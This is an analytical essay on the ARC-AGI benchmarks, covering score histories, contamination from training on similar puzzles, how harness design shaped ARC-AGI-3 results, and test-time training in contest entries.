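| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

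In the early years, search did better than reused knowledge. The winning program of 2020 had only a library of hand-written grid operations, and it tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. GPT-3, which had learned from an enormous amount of text, solved none of the puzzles. Over the next four years, developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold, yet GPT-4o still solved only one puzzle in twenty when it answered directly.

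This is good evidence that the models' stored methods did not carry over to new rules when the models had to answer at once. It is weaker evidence that a new rule always requires search, because a model can also fail by losing track of the grid's cells. Tests on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, suggest how much this can matter. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 80% on puzzles about counting, where the answer is often a very small grid, while people scored 61%. On puzzles about removing clutter, where the solver has to copy out the rest of a large grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

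The early success of search also exposed a weakness in the test. The 2020 contest entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, and nearly all of the successful entries used brute-force search. About half of ARC-AGI-1 was therefore simple enough for a program to solve by trying short combinations of operations. ARC-AGI-2 was designed to resist this kind of search, and the 2020 winner's score of 1.6% on it suggests that the design worked.

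Scores began to rise steeply in late 2024 with contest systems that train on each puzzle and with a preview version of o3, which reached 88% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, every system in the first round of tests scored 3% or less. Twenty months after ARC-AGI-2's release, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on it, compared with 66% for the average human participant.

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best systems. Ten leaderboard entries since June 2026 score exactly 98.5%, so the remaining errors may come from an ambiguous or faulty puzzle that better reasoning would not solve. ARC-AGI-2 still separates smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

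### Retrieval, reasoning and knowledge coverage

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains this history by arguing that base models can only retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, so they fail on unfamiliar tasks, even elementary ones. It adds that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data, but the Foundation thinks they remain tied to what they know. In its view, they can automate a field only if the base model's training covers it well and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The Foundation says human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in this way.

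The first half of this theory fits the scores well, but the second half is harder to accept as stated because it draws too sharp a contrast with people. Human reasoning depends on knowledge too, as Franklin's crew found in the Arctic. People do well on ARC-AGI partly because the designers restricted it to concepts that every child has, which gives people excellent knowledge coverage by the Foundation's own standard.

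The Foundation also doesn't say how to measure coverage. GPT-4o scored 5% even though its training data surely covered objects, counting and symmetry. Knowledge of these concepts therefore can't explain the later rise in scores, which must have come from something else, such as practice at reasoning or on similar puzzles. If "coverage" includes that practice, the claim becomes more plausible but also circular, unless someone specifies which puzzles a model's training covers before seeing its scores.

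Very small networks raise another difficulty. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values, trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, and still gets 20% on ARC-AGI-1. It has no broad knowledge, although its designers built in some assumptions about grids. A network with seven million parameters gets 45%, but this is weaker evidence against the Foundation. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) points out that networks of that type train on other ARC puzzles and so learn what such puzzles are usually like.

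There is also some direct evidence that models form general ideas about these puzzles. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles from three parts: a layout, a way of selecting objects, and an action such as recolouring or moving them. They used it to make 1,600 new puzzles, then recorded the internal activations of Qwen3.5-27B, an open reasoning model, after it read the examples in each one.

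Mondorf and colleagues tested whether two puzzles with the same action were closer together in these activations than two puzzles with different actions. In the middle layers they were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell only to 71.6% when the comparison was between puzzles that looked alike, and measurements of the grids' appearance alone gave 60%. The model therefore represents something like "move an object" across puzzles that otherwise have little in common. However, the model may not use this information when it solves a puzzle, because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

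### How a test of novelty wears out

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could contaminate the test without ever seeing the hidden puzzles:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC-AGI format.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A verifier checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle can produce millions of puzzles. Finding the correct answers may take a lot of search, but that search is amortised because it happens before the test, so the score no longer measures how the model deals with something new.

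How well this works depends on how complicated the rules are. Suppose each puzzle combines one of 10 layouts with one of 20 ways of selecting an object and one of 20 actions. That gives 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 possible rules, and a million random puzzles would include each one about 250 times. If a rule has two steps, each with its own selection and action, there are 1.6 million possible rules, and a million puzzles would include about 46% of them. With three steps there are 640 million, and a million puzzles would include fewer than 0.2%. The combined rules of ARC-AGI-2 should therefore lose their novelty more slowly, although a model that has practised all the parts may get better at combining them.

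Mondorf and colleagues found that a small network did much better when it was trained on more examples of each rule. They trained the network, which had 18 million parameters, on their 1,600 puzzles and then gave it new inputs for the same rules. It got 17.6% of the answers right with three examples of each rule and 77.4% with 24. The best of the large reasoning models they tested got 63.5% with three examples. The small network had no general knowledge and could not write out its reasoning.

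Material for this kind of practice has been public for some time. *ARC Prize 2024* mentions a collection of 400,000 artificial puzzles in the ARC-AGI style and a program that generates unlimited new examples of the 400 public training puzzles.

The Foundation believes that dense practice has affected scores on both ARC-AGI sets. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, but the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6. Two different colours picked at random from the ten would match both digits one time in 90.

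This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC-AGI material and recognised the format. But the model could have learned the colours from the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and the many websites that discuss them, so the evidence doesn't show that it had trained on millions of look-alikes. It also doesn't show that any hidden puzzle had leaked, or that the model would have scored lower without this knowledge. Chollet and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped.

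To estimate the size of the effect, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which doesn't change the puzzles themselves, and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its average fell from 23% to 15%. Familiarity with the digits therefore seems to have helped, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and about two-thirds on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the loss may also have come from difficulty reading rows of punctuation marks.

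Newly written puzzles are a more natural check, but the results are hard to interpret. *PotARCin* introduced 50 handmade puzzles, on which GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31%, 45% and 64%. The same models had scored between 84% and 89% on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which at least some leading models had reportedly trained on. The paper considers its puzzles harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, so lost familiarity can explain only part of the drop. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. A convincing test would match old and new puzzles for difficulty by giving both to the same people, which *PotARCin* did not do.

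Together, these results make it very likely that training on similar puzzles has raised the scores, but they don't show that it accounts for most of the rise. No one outside the companies that built the best models of late 2026 knows how many such puzzles those models trained on.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Even on a puzzle that is new to it, a model can get the right answer using a rule the designer didn't intend. In the made-up puzzle above, "output the highest digit" fits both examples as well as "output the colour of the longest bar" does, but on the test grid it gives 9 instead of 3. A person who sees colours wouldn't think of this rule, because no colour is higher than another.

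Beger and colleagues checked how often this happens. They gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state its rule as well as its answer. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the solver had to give the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by colour number and removed the first two, which fitted the examples but failed on the test grid.

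With access to programming tools, o3 got 76% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave, and leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%. The comparison also favours people because they saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with digits. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

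These shortcuts suggest that o3 and the others did not always grasp the designer's idea. But simple retrieval doesn't explain the shortcuts well, because hardly anyone would have written down a rule such as "the second smallest of the rarest values". They look more like the product of a search that accepts the first rule that fits the examples. The examples are only a weak check on a rule, since several rules may fit them and only one is intended.

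Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures and could run code, it stated the intended rule 40% of the time but got only 29% of the answers right, because it often produced the wrong grid after stating the right rule.

*PotARCin* looks for the opposite problem, in which a model produces the right grid without firmly understanding the rule. For each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The three leading models passed all five tests on only 38% to 58% of the puzzles. The paper concludes that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. For instance, GPT-5.4 failed to invent a valid pair in 113 of the 639 cases where its own program was correct.

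"Contradict" is too strong, however, because every test started a new conversation. The model could not see its earlier program and had to infer the rule again, so its failures may only show that it doesn't find the rule every time.

Mondorf and colleagues found similar unreliability by giving models ten test grids per puzzle instead of the usual one or two. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its 63.5% accuracy had applied independently to each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a partial rule or one it applied inconsistently. An ordinary ARC-AGI score would often count these cases as the same.

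## Interactive games with no instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with worked examples, so the solver has all the evidence it needs before it starts. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games in which the solver has to gather the evidence itself. It gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning by making moves and watching what happens.

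### Learning a game by playing it

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game uses some or all of seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between the player's moves, so fast reflexes don't help. Language models receive the grid as text, with a short prompt telling them they are playing a game and their goal is to win.

In a made-up game of this type, pressing one key slides a blue square to the left. When the square bumps into a yellow block, the block turns grey and a gap opens in a wall. The player guesses that yellow blocks are switches and that the way out is through the gap, and going through it ends the level. The second level has two switches, and each closes the gap that the other opens. To solve it, the player needs the rule from the first level, a new observation, and a plan for the order of the moves.

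The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities that such games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The static puzzles mostly tested model-building. As before, the designers assumed only core knowledge. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they gave each game a four-character code instead of a name, because a name could reveal what the player has to do.

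### How the designers checked for novelty

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are fully private, for the Foundation's contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. Training a model on every public game would therefore give it practice with the format but little with the rules of the test games.

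The designers also compared the games with one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Suppose each game needs a 200-line program. The pair fails if one program of 200 lines or fewer can play both. But if the two programs share 150 lines, a combined program needs 250 lines, and the pair passes. The check rules out near-copies but allows games that share most of their parts, so a new game in this set may be largely a new combination of old mechanics.

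A second check removed games that a player could win by luck. A program making random moves had to fail every level after the first in a run of a million moves, and the designers wanted its chance of completing a level to be at most 1 in 10,000. They were more lenient with the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In one public game, random play completes the first level one time in 355.

Systematic search is harder to exclude. In the summer of 2025 the Foundation held a trial contest with three hidden games. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small network that learned to predict which moves would change the screen. The runner-up scored 6.71% by building a map of the screens it had already seen and the moves that connected them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both entries as exploring as many moves as possible to find a winning sequence. Without general knowledge to draw on, both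 got further than the first language models tested the following spring, though on different games.

### A score that counts moves

The score compares the number of moves a player makes with the number people needed. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the player takes *a* moves, the level earns

*S* = [min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)]².

The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Squaring heavily penalizes extra moves, so a player who takes ten times as many moves as people did would score 1% for the level. In practice that player would score zero, because the Foundation saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times as many moves as people did.

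Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, which makes 15 in total. Suppose a model finishes three of the five levels and takes twice as many moves as people on each. Each level earns (1/2)² = 0.25, so the game score is

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 ÷ 15 = 10%.

If it had matched the human baseline on those three levels, it would have scored 40%, the maximum for finishing three of five levels. The final result is the average score over all games, not the share of games won. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than people, or by matching people on some levels and never finishing others.

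The human baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median result among those who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% applies only to people as a group.

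This formula counts moves made in the game, not thinking. A player can work through a thousand plans mentally, or in a computer program, and only the moves of the plan it carries out will count, whereas if it tries ten ideas in the game, all of those moves count. ARC-AGI-3 therefore discourages searching by trial and error in the game and rewards players that can learn the rules in few moves and then search in a model of the game.

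### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models tested, at 0.50%. A player that completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%. So the models were either failing most of these tutorial levels or wasting many moves on them. Progress was slow at first, and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records a new high of 1.5%.

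Scores then rose very fast. The table shows results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The provider adapter, which the Foundation added later, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
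| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% figure for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize lists the model at 97.72% without naming the harness. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses only these two harnesses, so the higher figure presumably belongs to the adapter. If so, Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and slightly worse on the adapter.

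Models that did well on static puzzles did not always do well at the games. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 at a time when it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Among smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9% and 81.7%, but score 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain part of that gap. Still, a model can evidently be good at finding a rule in examples it is given but poor at producing its own examples.

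The top score was also high in the Foundation's contest, whose entries must be open source and able to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* reports that Tufa Labs won again, this time with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026). Testing these entries protects the private games from leaks better than testing commercial models does, because no game has to pass through a model developer's servers.

### Forgetting between moves

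OpenAI investigated the official harness because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score seemed strange for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its staff found that the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

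The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells and takes up at least that many characters, so the model could look back over at most about 42 screens. A person in the same position would have to play with only a few notes and the most recent screens to refer to, and no other memory of the game.

OpenAI changed the setup to keep the hidden reasoning and to use compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long, instead of deleting old text. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The model thought less before each move and followed plans for longer.

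The Foundation replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides have a point, since the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide what to write down for a successor that will remember nothing else. This is a real skill, but the human testers didn't need it, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. By September the Foundation had decided to report results from both harnesses.

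### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is the most detailed account of how a model succeeds at these games. It gives scores and costs at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
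|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Effort made almost no difference to the score with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness, probably because the model then had to reconstruct its understanding of the game every turn, which took time. The lowest effort settings were also among the most expensive. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but extra thought before each move may have saved money by reducing the number of moves.

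The bottom row seems to support the reuse side of the debate. If a model can score 96.7% on unfamiliar games with its reasoning switched off, it seems to be playing them by something like reflex. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a related conclusion, that the scaffolding around the model mattered more than the reasoning setting. The table supports at least that conclusion, since 96.7% is 34 points above the best result on the standard harness.

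The stronger conclusion doesn't follow, because ARC Prize never says what the "none" setting switches off. It may stop only the hidden reasoning, in which case the model could still reason at length in its visible reply. The prompt published with the launch of ARC-AGI-3 allowed this, since the harness took the last action in a reply as the move and passed the whole reply to the next turn.

This would also explain why "none" scored twice as well as "low" in the standard column. At "low", the model may have done its thinking in the hidden channel, which the harness discarded, and at "none" in the visible one, which the harness kept. Publishing how much text Astra wrote per move at each setting would be an easy way to check this guess. Until someone does, we can't conclude from the 96.7% score that new games need no deliberate reasoning. Even a model that answered immediately could learn by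 trying moves in the game.

### Fewer moves than people

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the Foundation expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

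The comparison somewhat favors the model. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they completed, so they had a reason to finish quickly but not to save moves. Pressing a key to see what happens is often the fastest way for a person to learn. Like the testers, Astra was not told how it would be scored, but it could deliberate before every move without getting tired or running out of session time. It was also much more expensive: its cheapest run on the semi-private set cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize puts the human cost at roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

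Even so, a player that makes fewer moves gathers less evidence from the game, so it has to learn more from each observation. Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each button did and which steps came next. One note for a game with adjustable arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies an arm by its colour. Another records the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction it is facing and that it is carrying nothing.

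Such notes are good evidence that the model formed an explicit picture of rules it had not been told. They are less informative about search, because a list of steps shows only the chosen plan and would look the same whether the model compared fifty plans or thought of only one.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model can write and run code. The search was visible there because Astra wrote programs to read the board, simulate the game, search for routes and plan moves. In a maze game with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what appeared on the screen.

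Astra searched the maze with an old method found in standard textbooks, but no textbook could have given it a model of this particular maze and how its guards behave. It already knew how to search, and it used search to find the answer it didn't know. But the experiment doesn't show that Astra needed the programs, because it scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the adapter, which isn't a coding sandbox. Running the same games in PRO-LONG with and without permission to write search code would show how much the code contributed.

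### What human designers put into the harness

A harness can supply human strategies as well as preserve a model's memory. In an early test reported in *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant of one public game and scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another public game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The Foundation takes this as evidence that the harness contained its designers' own strategies and that these strategies fail on games the designers had not seen.

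The example doesn't support that conclusion very well. The researchers had built their harnesses around three public games, and both the 97.1% and the zero came on other games. According to the same report, the Duke harness let the model run Python code to pick out the relevant parts of its history, which is closer to a better memory than to a strategy for a particular game. The zero shows that the benefit was unreliable, but measuring how unreliable would take the results for all 25 games.

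Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further and built a method of inquiry into a harness called Schema. It has the model play in the way a physicist might:

1. The model decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program.
3. It tests the program against everything that has happened so far and corrects it where the two disagree.
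4. It plans its moves inside the program, plays them, and revises the program if the game does something unexpected.

Steps 2 and 3 search for rules and test them against the record of play, and step 4 searches for moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings. The model's weights were the same each time, so the harness must account for the whole difference, and organised search appears to have added more than memory did.

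I would not treat the 57-point difference between the last two results as an exact measure of what search contributes. Schema also let the model run code, and its designers could study the public games while they worked. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Testing a version of Schema that wrote the program but could not plan inside it would isolate the effect of search.

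A narrower method can work about as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness based on general software for building agents. The agent reads a log of its earlier moves and writes its next plan to a file, and a separate program carries out the plan and records the results. This design draws on the PRO-LONG research, in which an agent kept its history in an outside log and looked up only the relevant parts. It achieved similar scores to Schema and another specialised harness with about a sixth to a quarter as many billed tokens.

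### Why the scores rose

Memory settings explain a large part of the rise, but they can't explain most of it. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. With the reasoning kept and long conversations condensed, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and five weeks later Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

Human strategy explains even less of the official results, because the adapter stores and condenses the model's thoughts but contributes no ideas about how to play. People designed the training that made Astra good at exploring and modelling, but that is true of everything a model can do. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as chain of thought did when it went from a prompting technique to part of how developers train reasoning models. Astra's notes and simulators look like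 another case, since Schema had to prescribe that way of working in July and a model adopted much of it unprompted by September.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credited it with strong logical reasoning and noted that it had completed five public games no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considered targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible causes of the gain, which Anthropic, the model's developer, had not explained. The article added that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

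A model that improves far more on one set of unfamiliar games than on others may well have been trained for that set. This inference is weaker when the sets differ in difficulty, because a harder or easier set can hide or exaggerate the same improvement. Training material would be plentiful. A game registers when a player completes a level, so a developer could generate games and reward success automatically, as with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* mentions more than a million recorded plays.

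A model could not easily have learned the rules of a private game through practice, because the private games share so little with the public ones. But it could have learned to approach any such game by pressing each key once, seeing what changed, looking for things that react to being touched, and assuming that later levels build on earlier ones. This would be a very general form of amortised search, because the model would have stored a way of investigating rather than an answer. The Foundation would count training on thousands of look-alike games as overfitting to the format. That is fair for its purpose of comparing general ability, though people who have played many video games bring the same habits to the test.

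For each game, the Foundation estimates the fewest moves needed by someone who already understands the rules, which could help to separate knowledge from investigation. The gap between that number and the best first attempt by a human player is roughly how many moves people use to explore. If a model came very close to the minimum on its first attempt, it would have hardly explored, and we might suspect that it already knew the rules. ARC Prize's analysis compares Astra only with the human baseline, and a player that uses half as many moves as the typical person may still be exploring a lot.

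The results are consistent with models bringing general methods of investigation to a new game, learning its particular rules by acting, and then planning. They fit poorly with the claim that a model can only reproduce stored answers. The evidence from Schema gives a coarse indication of how much search contributes, but its contribution remains uncertain because nobody has yet varied the amount of planning while holding memory, tools and the model fixed.

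### Beyond closed games

ARC Prize itself stresses how limited the games are. They give a player assurances that an engineer investigating a faulty bridge doesn't have. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has fixed rules and a fixed way to win. A player can undo a move or restart a level, so exploring carries little risk. The player also knows that a solution exists and that somebody has found it in about 20 minutes or less.

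Choosing a goal in these games is easier than it sounds, because the designer has already decided what counts as winning. The player has to discover what that is, and the end of the level confirms a correct guess. Planning toward that result is search over outcomes within the small world of the game. But the goal lasts only until the game ends, so we learn little about whether a model would keep a goal across tasks.

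Gary Marcus has long argued that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he was delighted to see Astra building them. He called the robustness of this ability the key question and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't settle how robust the ability is, because every game in the set has rules simple enough for an ordinary person to discover in one sitting.

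Like the static puzzles, the games test new rules and new combinations of familiar ideas but don't require a new concept. ARC Prize says it is considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as the test of open-ended innovation. It will be harder to score than ARC-AGI-3, because a program can easily check whether a player has won a game, but no program can yet determine whether an idea is both new and worth having.

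## Training on the problem itself and searching for programs

Most of the language models in the last two sections kept their weights fixed while they worked on a puzzle or a game. The winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC-AGI contests updated theirs by training on the few examples in each new puzzle before answering it. Other contestants searched for a short computer program that expressed the puzzle's hidden rule, and some combined the two methods.

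### How test-time training works

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe a system that treats each puzzle as follows:

1. It holds out one example, shows the model the others and asks for the missing output. Repeating this for every example turns one puzzle into several small training tasks.
2. It makes more tasks by reordering the examples, rotating or reflecting the grids, and swapping colours.
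3. It trains the model briefly on all these tasks.
4. It gives the trained model several rotated and reflected versions of the real test grid, and turns the answers back to the original position.
5. It takes a vote, and the two most common answers become its two attempts.
6. It discards the changes to the weights and moves on to the next puzzle.

A puzzle with three examples gives three tasks, each with two visible examples, or six tasks if the order of those two matters. A grid can be rotated or reflected in eight ways, which raises the total to 48 tasks. Ten colours can also be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways. The researchers used a limit of 250 tasks per puzzle.

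The made-up puzzle about coloured bars shows why this can help. Its rule is to output the colour of the longest bar, but a model that sees only the first example may guess "copy the colour of the bottom row". When the second example is held out, that guess gives 5 instead of 8, and training moves the weights away from it. "Output the highest digit" fits both examples but fails when the colours change. Swapping 8 and 2 changes the second example's answer to 2, but its highest digit is then 5. The system can run this check only because its designers knew that the digits stand for colours and that their numerical order is irrelevant.

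Training tries to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *E*, *x*; θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* is the held-out input, *y* is its correct output, *E* is the set of visible examples, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct output. The sum runs over all the training tasks. Akyürek and colleagues add similar terms for the outputs of the visible examples, starting with the second example.

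Suppose an output has nine cells and the model gives the right colour in each a probability of 0.9. The correct grid then has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and adds 0.95 to the loss. Raising the probability per cell to 0.99 raises the grid's probability to 0.91 and lowers its loss to 0.09. Large grids need a much higher probability per cell, because with 900 cells, even 0.99 per cell leaves only about one chance in 8,500 of getting the whole grid right.

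During this training, the system trains an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that it adds to the original weights. The original weights don't change, so deleting the adapter restores the original model. A 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights contains a million numbers, but an adapter for it can be the product of a 1,000-by-16 table and a 16-by-1,000 table, which together contain only 32,000.

### What each part contributed

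Akyürek and colleagues tested their method on 80 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had already trained on artificial ARC-style puzzles. The model scored 5% with fixed weights and 29% with test-time training. They then changed one part of the method at a time to test its effect.

| Change to the method | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|
| No rotations, reflections or colour swaps | 55% |
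| Training on single input–output pairs, with no other examples in view | 38% |
| One adapter for all the puzzles instead of one each | 24% |
| No loss on the visible examples' outputs | about 10% |

A single shared adapter kept roughly 70% of the improvement that separate adapters for each rule had made over fixed weights. Much of the gain may therefore have come from getting used to this set of puzzles in general. This remains uncertain because the shared adapter had also trained on the examples of the puzzle it was answering. Training it only on the examples from the other 79 puzzles would show how much a model gains from practice with the format alone.

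The method also helped on language tasks, but less. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. A shared adapter did better there than separate ones.

A larger model with eight billion parameters reached 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1's public validation puzzles. Those scores are now outdated, but the ablations are still useful because researchers could remove the system's parts one by one, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

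### Three contests

The ARC Prize contests limit the resources a program can use and how long it can run. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, a program runs without internet access on four modest graphics chips and has twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each.

In 2024 the ARChitects team scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that the team's system trained a language model on each puzzle's examples and then searched for answers. It built candidate grids piece by piece, dropped any partial grid whose probability fell below a cut-off, and ranked the finished grids by the probability the model gave them across several rotated or reflected views. Its score therefore reflects search among answers as well as training.

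MindsAI, the team with the highest score that year, measured the two effects separately. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) report that answering altered versions of a puzzle and taking a vote among the answers multiplied accuracy on the private puzzles by 2.6. Training on each puzzle's examples brought a further threefold increase. Updating the weights therefore improved accuracy at least as much as producing more answers from the same weights.

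NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues put the cost at 20 cents per puzzle. The system extended the ARChitects' design, using a language model of at most four billion parameters and much more training data. NVIDIA credits synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering, and says that memorisation can't solve puzzles like these. But the team had trained the model on 3.26 million examples, counting altered copies, before it attempted the hidden puzzles. The model probably hadn't memorised the answers, but it had learned a lot about what ARC puzzles are like.

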